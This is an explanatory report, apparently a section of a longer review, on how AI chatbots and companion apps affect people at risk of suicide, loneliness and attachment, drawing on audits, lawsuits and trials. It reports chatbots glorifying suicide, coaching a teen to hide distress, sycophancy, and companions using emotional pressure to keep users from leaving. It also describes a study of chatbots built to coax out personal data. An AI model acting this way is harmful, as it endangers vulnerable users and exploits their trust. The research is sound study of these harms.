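The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general assistants 5.0, or about 2.7 without Grok. Both companion apps in the test were unsafe, but Grok did as badly as some of the companions, so the danger is not limited to chatbots sold as companions. The companions' replies also got worse as the danger grew. When the simulated user had a plan, the companions more often glorified suicide, encouraged the next step or gave harmful information.

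These counts are probably better for ranking the systems than for judging any one of them. Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check how the judging model, GPT-5.4, applied them to the transcripts. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as one of the safest systems. Four of the six experts agreed with the definition of substituting for professional care, so even specialists disagree about when support becomes a substitute. Nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 still contained at least one flagged reply.

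Real conversations show differences in style that a simulation might miss. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of users' chats with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. When users were vulnerable, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions and stayed engaged, and Character.AI had no dominant style. Replika's style resembles good listening, which may be why people confide in it, but the Singapore audit suggests that this style is not enough once someone is in danger.

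Some companies that make AI companions may have paid less attention to self-harm. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that all 10 general assistants it examined had a policy on self-harm content, compared with 7 of 15 companion platforms.

### When the user turns down help

Most tests measure whether a chatbot refers the user to outside help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Almost every general-purpose model now passes. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of their first replies.

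The scripted user then declined, in words such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

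In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 supplied crisis numbers, and when the user declined them it replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply was kind, but it put the model in the role of sole confidant, which suicide prevention training teaches volunteers to avoid. The model asked about the user's safety but did not mention outside help again. Across the 17 models, those that stopped recommending help soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80).

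However, repeating referrals is a poor measure of safety on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both did so persistently, but after the user changed the subject, Gemini asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies and Luna in 90.7%. A test that counted only referrals would also rank some fairly careful models near the bottom. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest harmful replies in the Singapore audit.

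Nobody yet knows how often a chatbot should repeat its advice to seek outside help before it drives people away. A counsellor would normally ask what is putting the person off, such as cost, a bad experience or fear of the police arriving. In tests with a scripted user, chatbots asked this in 2% of the replies that urged outside help. When the user disclosed suicidal intent rather than a passive wish to be dead, chatbots kept urging help through only 1.26 more refusals, though they were far more likely to return to the referral after a change of subject. The scripted user had no history and gave no reasons for refusing, and the researchers accessed the models directly, without the instructions or extra safety systems that a consumer app may add.

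### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the startup's technology and rehired its founders. According to Reuters (Brittain, 2025), she alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover". The complaint says that moments before his death, he told a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* that he would "come home right now". If that is accurate, his message was an indirect warning sign given within a role-play.

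Character.AI said its platform had safety features for minors, including measures to prevent conversations about self-harm. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers, including Garcia's, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, used ChatGPT first for schoolwork and later as a confidant. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to think it knew him better than his brother did, advised him against leaving a sign that his family might notice, and gave him harmful information. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in its court response that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him to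 help more than 100 times, and that he bypassed its safeguards in violation of OpenAI's terms.

Much of what the family and OpenAI each say could be true. A chatbot can refer someone to help a hundred times, and that person can still come to prefer talking to the chatbot instead. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Users are also likely to trust the chatbot most in those conversations.

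Raine's case is now part of a group of suits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February 2026 order that brought together 12 suits in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The group is still growing, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The proceedings are at an early stage, and in August the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

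### The states' lawsuits and the case against Google

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. They also accuse OpenAI of coaching people towards suicide. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) reports that Arizona also accuses ChatGPT of encouraging teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraging them from sharing it with parents or friends.

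The states' main legal charge is the narrower one that OpenAI claimed its product was safe when it was harmful, which would breach their consumer protection laws (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The cases may therefore depend on what OpenAI knew and told the public, and the states could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The eight complaints also share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better read as one set of allegations than as eight independent conclusions.

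OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users, that "no system can be perfect" and that rules should cover the whole industry. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but a small number could still be spending whole nights on it. Many of the allegations may predate August 2026, when the company released a version for teenagers with stronger protections. Common Sense Media found in October that some of those protections did not work as intended. California's attorney general sued in November, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he too accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

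The early November suit against Google concerns Gemini, used without a companion or persona. Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) describes a 13-year-old in North Carolina, called Emma in the complaint, who exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini on a school laptop, many of them about depression and suicide. Her school had blocked the Gemini app, but The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that she could still use the AI tools in Google's search engine.

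In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers allege that Gemini told Emma she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Her school's software for monitoring pupils' accounts raised an alarm, and her father intervened in time. Google says that it takes the claims very seriously and is reviewing them, and that the search feature has safeguards against self-harm. The complaint says that Emma had no history of mental illness, but no court has tested that claim.

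### Product or protected speech

In the US, the maker of a defective product may have to pay for injuries it causes, sometimes even if the maker was careful. But the First Amendment's protection of speech has for decades blocked suits that blame films, songs or games for a suicide.

In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, which left the question open. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot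 as product, not speech* therefore oversimplifies her ruling.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises the judge for giving the constitutional question a cursory analysis. Barthold (2026) supports FIRE's concern in *AI and the First Amendment*, arguing that without protection for AI output, the government could decide what AI is allowed to say. Opponents reply that a language model does not intend to communicate anything, so its output is not speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* takes this view, and noted in July 2026 that the courts had given no definitive guidance. Garcia's case was settled before a higher court could provide any.

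Judge Conway's line between defects and ideas will be hard to draw for a chatbot. An app with no age check, or one that cannot end a conversation about suicide, looks like a badly designed product. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it results from design decisions about training but reaches the user only as words. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product at all.

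### Are minors more vulnerable?

Younger users are probably at greater risk, although the evidence that age itself makes the difference is weaker than the lawsuits suggest. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often. These figures depend on what each teenager counted as encouragement, and the researchers did not see the conversations.

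Tests with fictional teenagers give mixed results. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, most chatbots offer crisis resources when a simulated teenager discloses suicidal thoughts, and newer models respond much better than older ones to direct statements. The same review cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content in 44% of its replies to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. Chatbots are worst at recognising disclosures made gradually and in a casual or joking tone, which is how teenagers tend to make them.

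Younger teenagers are also likely to be harmed more because they trust AI companions' advice more than older ones do. A 13-year-old usually cannot book a therapy appointment without a parent, so advice to keep things from parents is especially dangerous. Adults have also died. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages in five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so a safeguard only for minors would not have covered three of the five.

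### Why the cases cannot give a rate

By October 2026 there were dozens of private suits against OpenAI. The number of suits is almost no evidence of how often chatbots contribute to suicide, because so many people use them. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about nine in every 100,000. In late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. At the world's average rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT affected nobody.

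If chatbots raised each user's suicide risk by 2%, about 1,400 more people would die each year worldwide, and most of their families would never read the chats. A 2% reduction would prevent as many deaths and lead to no lawsuits. A few dozen court cases are compatible with either effect. The cases show what a chatbot may have written to particular people, in great detail where the logs are complete, but like the Stanford chat logs, they come from people who already believed that a chatbot had done harm.

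In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Like the company's figure for psychosis and mania, this estimate includes people whatever the cause of their distress, and 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. Even so, a small change in the model's replies could affect many people.

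OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose those conversations because they were hard, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would give a misleadingly high number of failures. To estimate a real rate, independent researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't confide in chatbots, and follow both groups through their health records.

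### Lives saved, therapy bots and the shortage of care

For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help. The World Health Organization counts about 13 mental health workers for every 100,000 people worldwide, and in low-income countries fewer than one in ten people who need care receive it. Even in rich countries, people can wait months for care. A chatbot that is clearly worse than a good therapist could still be better than no help, but only if it does not make people less likely to accept care when it becomes available.

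Some users say that a companion saved their lives. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. They may well be right, but nobody can check what each of them would have done otherwise. Bereaved families face the same difficulty in court. The survey also could not include anyone whom the app had failed, since people who died or stopped using it would not have answered. Replika has changed its models since, so its poor results in the Singapore audit do not contradict what those students remembered.

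Purpose-built therapy bots have better evidence behind them. The best-known trial of a generative one tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on therapy conversations written by experts. Michael Heinz and colleagues, who reported the results in 2025, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among those with depression, symptom scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

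That is a large effect, and it shows that emotional trust in a machine can do good. But a waiting list is an easy comparison, because people who know they are getting nothing tend to improve less than people who get any kind of attention. The trial also excluded anyone who was actively suicidal, so it is not evidence that Therabot works in a crisis. Staff monitored the conversations throughout and intervened 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety, and another 13 times to correct something inappropriate Therabot had written.

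## Attachment and the difficulty of stopping

Therabot's users grew attached to the chatbot and felt better for it, at least over four weeks. But attachment can also keep people returning to a character after the conversations have stopped helping them much. Researchers have looked for this in month-long trials, surveys taken a year apart and users' chat logs, and have reached quite different conclusions about how worried to be.

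### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish how much people enjoy something (liking) from how strongly they are drawn to it (wanting). The two usually go together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed that one can occur without the other. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food and would have starved with it beside them. They still showed the usual signs of pleasure when something sweet was put in their mouths. In addiction the opposite often happens, and drug users crave the drug more while enjoying it less.

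People experience a milder version when they scroll through their phones at midnight, bored but unable to stop. With an AI character, a user would find the conversations duller each week but miss them more. A company could easily overlook this. Ratings of single replies measure liking, and counts of return visits come closer to measuring wanting, but neither measures whether the user is better off.

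### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, looked for this pattern in two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied the strength of relationship-seeking in Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a social bond, such as claiming feelings or past experiences, confiding in the user and showing personal interest.

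The researchers did this with a steering vector. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and they found a change to those numbers that made the model more relationship-seeking. They made five versions of the model, from warmest to coldest, by adding the full change, adding half of it, changing nothing, subtracting half and subtracting all of it. They chose this method over written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

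In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, while the other half debated British policy. Half also had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey a month later. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the larger trial.

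| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no significant difference) | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
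| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

The early appeal of the warm versions faded because people gradually tired of them and, to about the same degree, came to like the cold ones more. A company that chose between two versions based on first-day ratings would therefore overestimate how much users would enjoy the warmer one a month later.

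The version with half-strength warmth produced the most engagement, attachment and desire for AI companionship in future, while the full-strength version put some people off. This makes the problem harder to notice, because people became most attached to a version that was only moderately friendly.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting had begun to separate from liking. The averages are consistent with this, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it reflects the end of the trial. Being sad that something is over is also different from being unable to stop. The researchers paid participants to turn up, and nobody in the trial tried to stop.

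In one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time at the very end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random. Overall, participants did not say goodbye significantly more often to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

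The researchers also looked at each participant's trends and described 23% as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. But wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two trends had been unrelated. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional matters, it was one more for every 11.

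Using a warm version of the AI for a month, rather than a cold one, had no measurable effect on mental health. It changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, which was not significant. The warm versions did improve people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Participants who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group seems to have improved while the emotional group stayed the same. So confiding in an AI every weekday probably did these people no harm, but it may have taken up time they could have spent on something better.

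Memory made surprisingly little difference, given how strongly Day's users reacted to being remembered. Among people whose AI had no memory, the warm versions were still rated 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. A friendly manner may be enough to make people feel known.

The steering also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting slightly colder than those in the trials to 89% at one slightly warmer. Participants may therefore have become attached partly because the model agreed with them.

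The researchers then placed ordinary models on the same scale. They gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model matched a steering strength of 0.28, more than half the 0.5 strength that produced the most attachment. The prompts came from a set written to bring out this behaviour. The measurements also stop several model generations ago, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

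### What happens at the goodbye

A character can also make it harder to leave when someone tries to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they could just close the app. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

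The Harvard-led team then had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers marked the replies that put emotional pressure on the user to stay. They found such pressure in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation.

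The widely quoted 37% is the average for the first five apps. Across all 1,200 goodbyes, the rate was 31%. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.

Most often, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon. In 13% of the manipulative replies, it described physically holding the user back or said the user could not leave. The audit does not show that any company wrote or planned these lines. A language model playing a jealous boyfriend will probably produce them without being told to, because fiction is full of such scenes. But companies that earn more from longer sessions have little reason to remove them. The result for Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way.

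To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered in one of six ways, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed afterwards | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 | 0.9 |
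| Surprise at leaving so early | 43 | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies to users' goodbyes raised the number of messages people sent by up to 14 times, from an average of less than a quarter of a message per person. The largest increase in time spent was sixfold, or about 80 seconds. Some of the extra messages were people repeating themselves. In about 75% of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, users restated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

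Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie hinted at something unsaid. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, which is consistent with a brief protest. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. Participants rated their feelings only after they finished, so these explanations are less certain than the effect itself. In a second experiment, the hint did not change enjoyment and worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

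In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and judged the company behind it. Neediness and arm-grabbing made them more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it, but the hint did not. A company that relied on complaints would therefore have almost no reason to drop the hint, the tactic that held people longest.

These participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) predicts a stronger effect on people who are already attached. Users go to a companion for comfort, but a companion that seems distressed also appeals to their wish to look after others, so leaving means both losing comfort and seeming to abandon someone in need. Nobody has yet tested this directly. The lack of guilt among Jessie's users is only weak evidence against the prediction, since few people feel responsible for someone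 they have just met.

### How often people struggle to stop

Teenagers describe something close to what De Freitas predicts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. One poster wrote that a character acted upset when told its user would be away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot was not real. Some had given up sleep, schoolwork and time with other people. One had a panic attack after waking to find the site down.

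Other posts in the same collection describe ways chatbots helped. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to speak to a crush. Several valued having support when they needed it, without waiting for an appointment or a parent's permission.

The posts cannot show how common these problems are, because the researchers selected the posts by searching for words that suggest attachment, distress or overuse. They used a language model to estimate the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it attributed to teenagers were correctly labelled, but it missed a quarter of teenagers' posts.

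Severe problems look uncommon among adults. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 Americans a year after a five-week experiment with chatbots. It measured problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody reached 4. People assigned to use a chatbot every day during the experiment scored no differently a year later from those who had carried on as normal.

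Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings and difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). This held even for people who had started with purely practical aims, who resemble the Glasgow participants who drifted into emotional support. However, the problematic-use scale includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, and this overlap explains some of the stronger correlation. Suh and colleagues also measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first.

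Many users do stop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adults who used Character.AI. About a year later, 439 of them responded to a follow-up, and 108 of those had stopped using it. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to be still using it. Using it mainly for companionship, or confiding in it more, made no detectable difference. Most users can probably end their attachment to a character without much trouble, but a minority would find it hard.

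### Do companions make people lonelier?

In the short term they seem to do the opposite. De Freitas reviews experiments, including his own team's, in which talking to a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Feeling heard was the main reason. The relief came back each day over a week of use, but it did not build up. In another study, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt better and more connected to their university than students without the app.

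De Freitas also describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen student reduced loneliness more than with a supportive chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly face to face, and he notes that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison was somewhat uneven.

Longer trials tend to find little effect either way. In 2025 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw it as more human-like said it had affected their relationships more, so the average may hide differences between people. But the trial did not randomise how human-like people found the chatbot, so this perception may not have caused the difference.

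In a larger trial, also reported in 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or by voice, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Those who trusted it more also became more emotionally dependent. However, the researchers randomised the type of conversation but not the amount, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The randomised comparisons showed small and mixed effects. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to reduce dependence.

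The year-long survey of Character.AI users is the main evidence of lasting harm. According to its subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the app more at the start were still using it more a year later. Heavier use at that point went with less time with others in person, which went with lower wellbeing. But each of these indirect links between early use and later wellbeing was tiny, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations, and there was no significant direct link.

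The order of events is also uncertain. The follow-up survey measured current use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, and the first survey did not cover time with other people. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then chatted more, but they would have given the same answers if the chatting had come first.

### Why the studies disagree

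These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in how long people used the chatbots, who chose to use them and who stayed to the end.

Relief from loneliness arrives within minutes, so a 15-minute experiment can detect it. Losing touch with friends would take months and a lot of chatting. Participants in the 21-day trial talked to their companion for a total of three and a half hours. Those in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues talked for a total of between about one hour 40 minutes and three hours 20 minutes. A user who is losing sleep over a character might spend that long with it in one evening. The trials are good evidence that light use has little lasting effect on the average adult, but they hardly test heavy use.

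Surveys include heavy users, but those users selected themselves. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. Such users would probably report lower wellbeing even if the app had no effect on them. The survey also found that more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, but use for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing. Time spent chatting is therefore a poor measure of risk by itself, since it doesn't distinguish someone enjoying an adventure story from someone who has nobody else to talk to.

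Dropout can distort a long study in either direction. Suppose a tenth of heavy users get much worse over a year. If only a tenth of that group answers the second survey, compared with a third of the other heavy users, those who got worse would make up about 3% of respondents instead of 10%. If people whose lives improved were the ones who stopped answering, harm would look more common than it was.

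The year-long survey lost 743 of its 1,182 participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The most intensive Character.AI users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for such initial differences but could not account for what happened to people after they dropped out. In the one-year study by Suh and colleagues, 74% of those who dropped out had reported a mental health condition, against 47% of those who stayed, so its low scores may understate problematic use. The month-long British trial kept 91% of the people who began it, and dropout was similar across versions.

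Results also depend on what an AI companion is compared with, since it can do better than a journal but worse than a fellow student. De Freitas criticizes even the strongest long-term studies of whether companions replace human contact for lacking a comparison group that didn't use AI.

On balance, AI companions seem to ease loneliness for a while, and light use has little effect on lasting wellbeing. People who use them heavily for companionship tend to feel worse, but nobody has yet shown how much of this the companions cause. If the average effect over a year is close to the survey's estimates, it is very small. A few people could still be seriously harmed, which is why some researchers have turned to studying individual conversations.

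### Reliance without visible harm

A person can rely heavily on a character without being harmed. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded how users relied on a character and, separately, whether that reliance had harmed them. They define emotional reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or weakens the user's own judgment.

The team used earlier research to list 14 overreliance behaviours, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. They separately listed 35 harms, ranging from distress to the breakdown of a marriage. An outcome counted as a harm only if it was linked to the AI. For example, distress at the character's response to news of a partner's affair counted, but grief over the affair itself did not.

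The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding 41 that were purely role-play. Three to five people read each history, labelled every message in context, and then reviewed their disagreements. They kept a label only if most of them supported it. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good, with a median of 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

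Of the 114 histories, 63.2% contained at least one overreliance behaviour and 10.5% (12 histories) contained observable harm. A single message was enough for a history to count towards the first figure, and only 9.8% of users' messages contained such behaviours. The most widespread was treating the character as a genuine companion, which included asking one about its life as a spy. The behaviours that best fit the word "overreliance" were rare. Users claimed an exclusive bond in five histories, said they did not need to talk to others in five, and described returning compulsively in one. Five histories contained 61% of all the messages with overreliance behaviours.

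The harms were often modest. The most common label was negative emotion, as when a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him and it asked his name. One woman felt guilty about not making more time for a character she credited with keeping her alive. Another user realised, while being comforted, how lonely they had been. Whether that counts as harm is debatable, since recognising loneliness can be the first step towards doing something about it.

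Nguyen and colleagues found that harms often appeared alongside overreliance, but their lists of overreliant behaviours and harms overlap. "Emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, so the two were bound to appear together. The study also cannot show whether overreliance leads to harm later, because half of the dated histories covered less than three hours. Harm that users never mentioned to the character would not be counted, so the true rate of harm could be well above 10.5%.

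The team also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically, which a company would need to do to step in early. To keep the conversations private, they ran three downloadable models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, on their own computers. Each model judged one message at a time, with up to five messages on either side for context. The team scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached their standard of 0.70. Every set-up missed all cases of compulsive return and of not needing other people, the two rarest behaviours and perhaps the most worrying.

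Detection would be much harder in real use than in this test. The researchers made one message in five a true case so that they could compare behaviours fairly. In the actual histories, users deferred to the AI's emotional judgment in about one message in 146. If a detector caught 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other messages, about four in five of its alarms would be right in the test, but only about one in nine in the real histories. Looking for repeated signals over weeks could make a detector more accurate, but the company would then have to keep analysing the conversations in which its users are most exposed.

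## What the company can do with the confidences and the character

A company could analyse users' conversations for overreliance, but it can also use them for many other purposes. Users trust the character, but the company is the one that can delete a message, contest a court order or decide whether the character will still be running next month. Many users have had no dealings with the company beyond ticking a box when they signed up.

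This matters most when the character makes promises. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two American consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told the user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A model playing a therapist tends to promise secrecy for the same reason it tends to claim a licence. A human therapist who makes that promise also keeps the notes and can lose their licence for breaking it, whereas the chatbot had no control over the records.

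### Chatbots designed to draw people out

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much personal information a chatbot can extract when built to do so. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of three downloadable models and four conversation styles.

| Style | What the chatbot did |
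|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally, with no instruction to collect anything |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal information at every turn |
| User-benefit | Answered the user's request, then asked for personal information |
| Reciprocal | Answered and asked, but also showed empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality |

The reciprocal style collected more personal information than the user-benefit style, which the researchers had expected to collect the most because people often trade privacy for something useful. Participants rated the reciprocal style much like the benign chatbot in many respects, including privacy risk, so most apparently did not notice what it was doing. King's College London publicised the study with the figure of up to 12.5 times as much personal information, which is the largest gap rather than the typical one.

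The reciprocal chatbot combined several tactics, so the trial cannot show whether empathy, the stories or the promise of confidentiality had the most effect. The participants were also paid to have one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who has confided in a companion for months might reveal far more, or might reveal little new because they have already shared so much.

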